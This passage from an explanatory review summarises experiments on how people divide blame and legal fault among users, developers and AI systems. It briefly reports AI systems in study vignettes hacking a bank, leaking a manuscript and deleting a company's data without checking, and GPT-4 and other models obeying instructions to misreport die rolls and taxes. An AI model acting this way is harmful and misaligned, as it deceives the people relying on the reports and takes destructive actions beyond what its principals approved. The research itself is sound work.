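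The comparison between the second and fourth experiments is less reliable because Brown explained in the second that he wanted the money for a political campaign, and the fourth left this out. The first experiment is a closer match because it also left this out. Brown's blame was 9 points lower in the fourth experiment than in the first, and the AI's was 10 points lower, which gives no reason to think that adding the developer reduces blame only for the user.

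The fifth experiment, which complicates the conclusion further, described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Brown's blame dropped to 28, far below its level in any earlier experiment, although the story involved no new people and he had asked for the same thing. A lawyer might therefore help a user by describing the software in more detail.

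Carro and Lagnado also think that their results count against the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still held a human responsible. But the gap concerns who deserves blame, and the developer in both stories plainly deserved some. To test whether people's intuitions allow for a gap, researchers would need a story in which the developer tested carefully and found no problems.

### Sharing control with a machine

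Awad and colleagues studied cars with a main driver and a second driver who watches and can take over. When the main driver steered correctly and the second swerved into a pedestrian, people mostly blamed the second driver, and they blamed it about equally whether it was a human or a machine.

When a human and a machine shared control of a car and both made a mistake, people blamed the machine less than the human. In these cases, the main driver headed for a pedestrian and the backup did nothing. People rated a machine main driver at 68 for blame and causal responsibility when its backup was another machine, but at 57 when its backup was a human. In a second study, participants rated a fully autonomous car at 76, a machine with a human backup at 60, and a machine backing up a human at 49.

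People blamed the machine less when a human was also in the car, even though it made the same mistake either way. The blame scores combine ratings of the car and its manufacturer, so this finding is directly relevant to manufacturers. It also resembles the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. In the hospital case, jurors who reacted this way would blame the developer less because the nurse had accepted the ranking.

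The pattern disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* cites work by Franklin and co-authors that found people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. The Florida jury assigned the Tesla driver twice the company's share of fault, which fits Awad and colleagues' result, but his own carelessness could also explain the split.

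An earlier study, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021), separated blame from other kinds of responsibility. About 200 Americans read descriptions of real defendants in Florida, with bail advice from either an AI program or a human judge. Another 200 or so read versions in which the AI or the judge made the decision. Both groups rated their agreement with statements expressing eight senses of responsibility, from −3 to 3.

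People held the AI and the human judge similarly responsible for causing the result and for compensation, and blamed them to a similar degree. But they were more willing to say that the human judge had the task of protecting the defendant or preventing new crimes, should make sure this happened, and had the authority and skill to do it. Blame was low for both, as people agreed least with the statements about blame and compensation.

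Participants therefore blamed the AI as much as they blamed a human for failing at a job they were less willing to give the AI. That is odd if blame requires a failure to do one's duty, but less so if people who "blame" an AI mostly mean that it caused something bad.

### Where the machine's share of fault goes

A jury can't assign fault to an AI system, so jurors who blame one have to assign that fault to another party. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* reports an experiment with 199 American mock jurors. Each read two of four stories, in which AI systems helped with a fake kidnapping, gave a harmful weight-loss plan, leaked a manuscript or deleted a company's data. After some training in what counts as legal fault, they divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself.

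Thirty-six percent of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. They did so in about 40% of answers about the manuscript but under 10% of answers about the weight-loss plan. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three people who had started with the same figures for the manuscript revised them differently.

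| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gives the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One scales up everyone's share | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One moves fault to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the law reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault, the third revision would cut her payment for a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000.

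In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user. Much of this came from scaling up the other shares, as in the second revision. After the researchers adjusted for that, 27% of the answers still moved fault away from the company. Interviews in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) suggest why some people blame the user. Responding to stories of AI systems behaving badly, many interviewees thought the human should have understood the system's limits, walked away or switched to another model. Others blamed the programmer, whom they saw as the source of whatever the technology does.

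The mock jurors also learned how their percentages would affect payment. Under one rule, a victim who is at least 50% at fault gets nothing. Only 10 of 258 answers changed enough to cross such a threshold, against 3 of 131 in a comparison group that learned only rules without thresholds. Jurors who crossed one rarely admitted why. One person raised the company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it might have to pay everything, by assuming that it had promised to keep the manuscript safe, though the story mentioned no promise.

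The paper therefore proposes joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI carelessly. If jurors shifted fault from the company to a user with no money, the victim could still collect the user's share of the damages from the company. This would not help when jurors shift fault to the victim.

### Humanlike wording

Like Rehak, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that talk of AI "agents" could help companies evade blame. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether humanlike wording changes people's opinions about AI, including about responsibility. They analyzed responses from 815 Americans, most of whom read one of two versions of articles about language models or recommendation systems. The humanlike version, for example, described how models "think and make the decisions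 they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by how responsible each was for several harms.

The wording of the articles made no substantial difference to the rankings. On a scale from 1 (most responsible) to 3 (least responsible), people who read the humanlike articles about language models gave the AI an average rank of 2.17 before reading and 2.19 after. Participants tended to rank the user as most responsible. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey did not, but they were rating who should reduce a risk.

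To check that a single session could change people's minds, Hou and colleagues gave another group articles about the dangers of AI. These readers came to see AI's effect on society more negatively, but they did not rank users and developers differently. Rankings of responsibility may therefore be hard to shift with any short reading. The articles were also general introductions to the technology. The experiment didn't test humanlike descriptions of a specific incident, which a company that wanted to avoid blame would use, for example by announcing that its agent had "decided" to delete a customer's files.

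Evidence is mixed on whether people blame an AI more when they think it has a mind. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo in which seeing a mind in an AI led people to blame it more and hold the human less accountable. Among the mock jurors, blame for the AI barely correlated with how far they thought AI could plan and control itself (0.12) or feel pleasure and pain (0.11). But those questions were about AI systems the jurors used in daily life, which might seem much less capable than the one in the story.

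### Whether delegation makes people readier to cheat

People may also behave worse when a machine does the work. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) used a game in which participants report ten die rolls and earn more for higher numbers. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a machine in one of three ways. In the second, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved much like those given no choice.

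| How the rolls were reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| By the participant | 95% |
| By a machine following the participant's rule for each number | About 75% |
| By a machine trained on examples the participant chose | About 50% |
| By a machine whose goal the participant set on a dial, from accuracy to profit | About 15% |

The dial let people get a dishonest result without writing a dishonest instruction. Köbis and colleagues think this made people feel less guilty about cheating.

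It is less clear that the machine itself made the difference, because nobody used the dial to instruct a human. In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the machine than from the human. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's research summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, reports some evidence of a difference when a second task, declaring income for tax, is included. Vague instructions seem to matter more than whether the recipient is a machine.

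GPT-4 obeyed instructions to cheat more readily than people did. When told to cheat fully on the die rolls, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and people 42%, although people earned a bonus for complying. In the tax task, the figures were 61% and 26%. The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four models are now old, and current ones may behave differently. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced cheating the most.

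The same temptation could arise at the hospital. A bed manager who would never tell a nurse to send a frail patient home might tell the bed-finding agent to free ten beds by noon, knowing that it usually does so by sending frail patients home. Onlookers might then blame her less than if she had given the order herself, just as people blamed Brown less when he only asked for money. But unlike Brown, who had no particular reason to expect a crime, she would know the likely result.

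### What it means to blame a machine

Blame ratings of characters in short stories are good evidence about what changes people's judgments, because experimenters usually assign the versions at random. The size of a rating is harder to interpret. In the version where the AI chose both the goal and the means, Brown had only mentioned his political plans, yet people rated his blame at 49 out of 100. They can hardly have thought him half as blameworthy as anyone could be. Some may have chosen the middle of the scale because they were unsure.

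The form of the question may also affect how much blame people assign to an AI. Carro and Lagnado asked for a separate score for each party, and the AI's blame score averaged over 70 when it chose to hack the bank. The mock jurors, who had to divide a fixed total of legal fault, gave the AI none in about three quarters of their answers. The different stories and the legal training could explain some of this gap. Real jurors also hear disputed evidence and argue with one another, whereas a short story states what happened.

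When we blame a person, we usually resent what she did and think she should feel guilty. People who blame an AI may only mean that it caused the harm. Awad and colleagues found no significant difference between participants' answers about blame and about cause, and the two were correlated in Lima and colleagues' study. But people sometimes distinguish blame from cause. They rated the AI that hacked the bank on Brown's orders 62 for cause and only 47 for blame, partly excusing it because it obeyed. They didn't excuse Brown for obeying the same order from the AI, and rated him 84 for cause and 87 for blame.

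Others use "the AI" as shorthand for the company behind it. One mock juror gave the AI 20% of the fault for leaking the manuscript but added that it was "up to the deployer to teach it that". If everyone had meant the company, all of the AI's share would have gone to the company once the AI was no longer an option, but the company usually did not get all of it. Another juror clearly meant the system itself, giving it 65% of the fault for deleting data without checking with anyone and giving none to the company, which "wasn't directly involved".

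Even this juror may only have thought that the system worked badly. Researchers could find out more by asking what should happen next. Someone who wants the system retrained or withdrawn is treating it as a dangerous product, while someone who wants a sincere apology from it is treating it much more like a person. Lima and colleagues' participants wanted AI decision-makers to justify their decisions as much as human decision-makers, but people can want reasons from a machine just to check whether it made a mistake.
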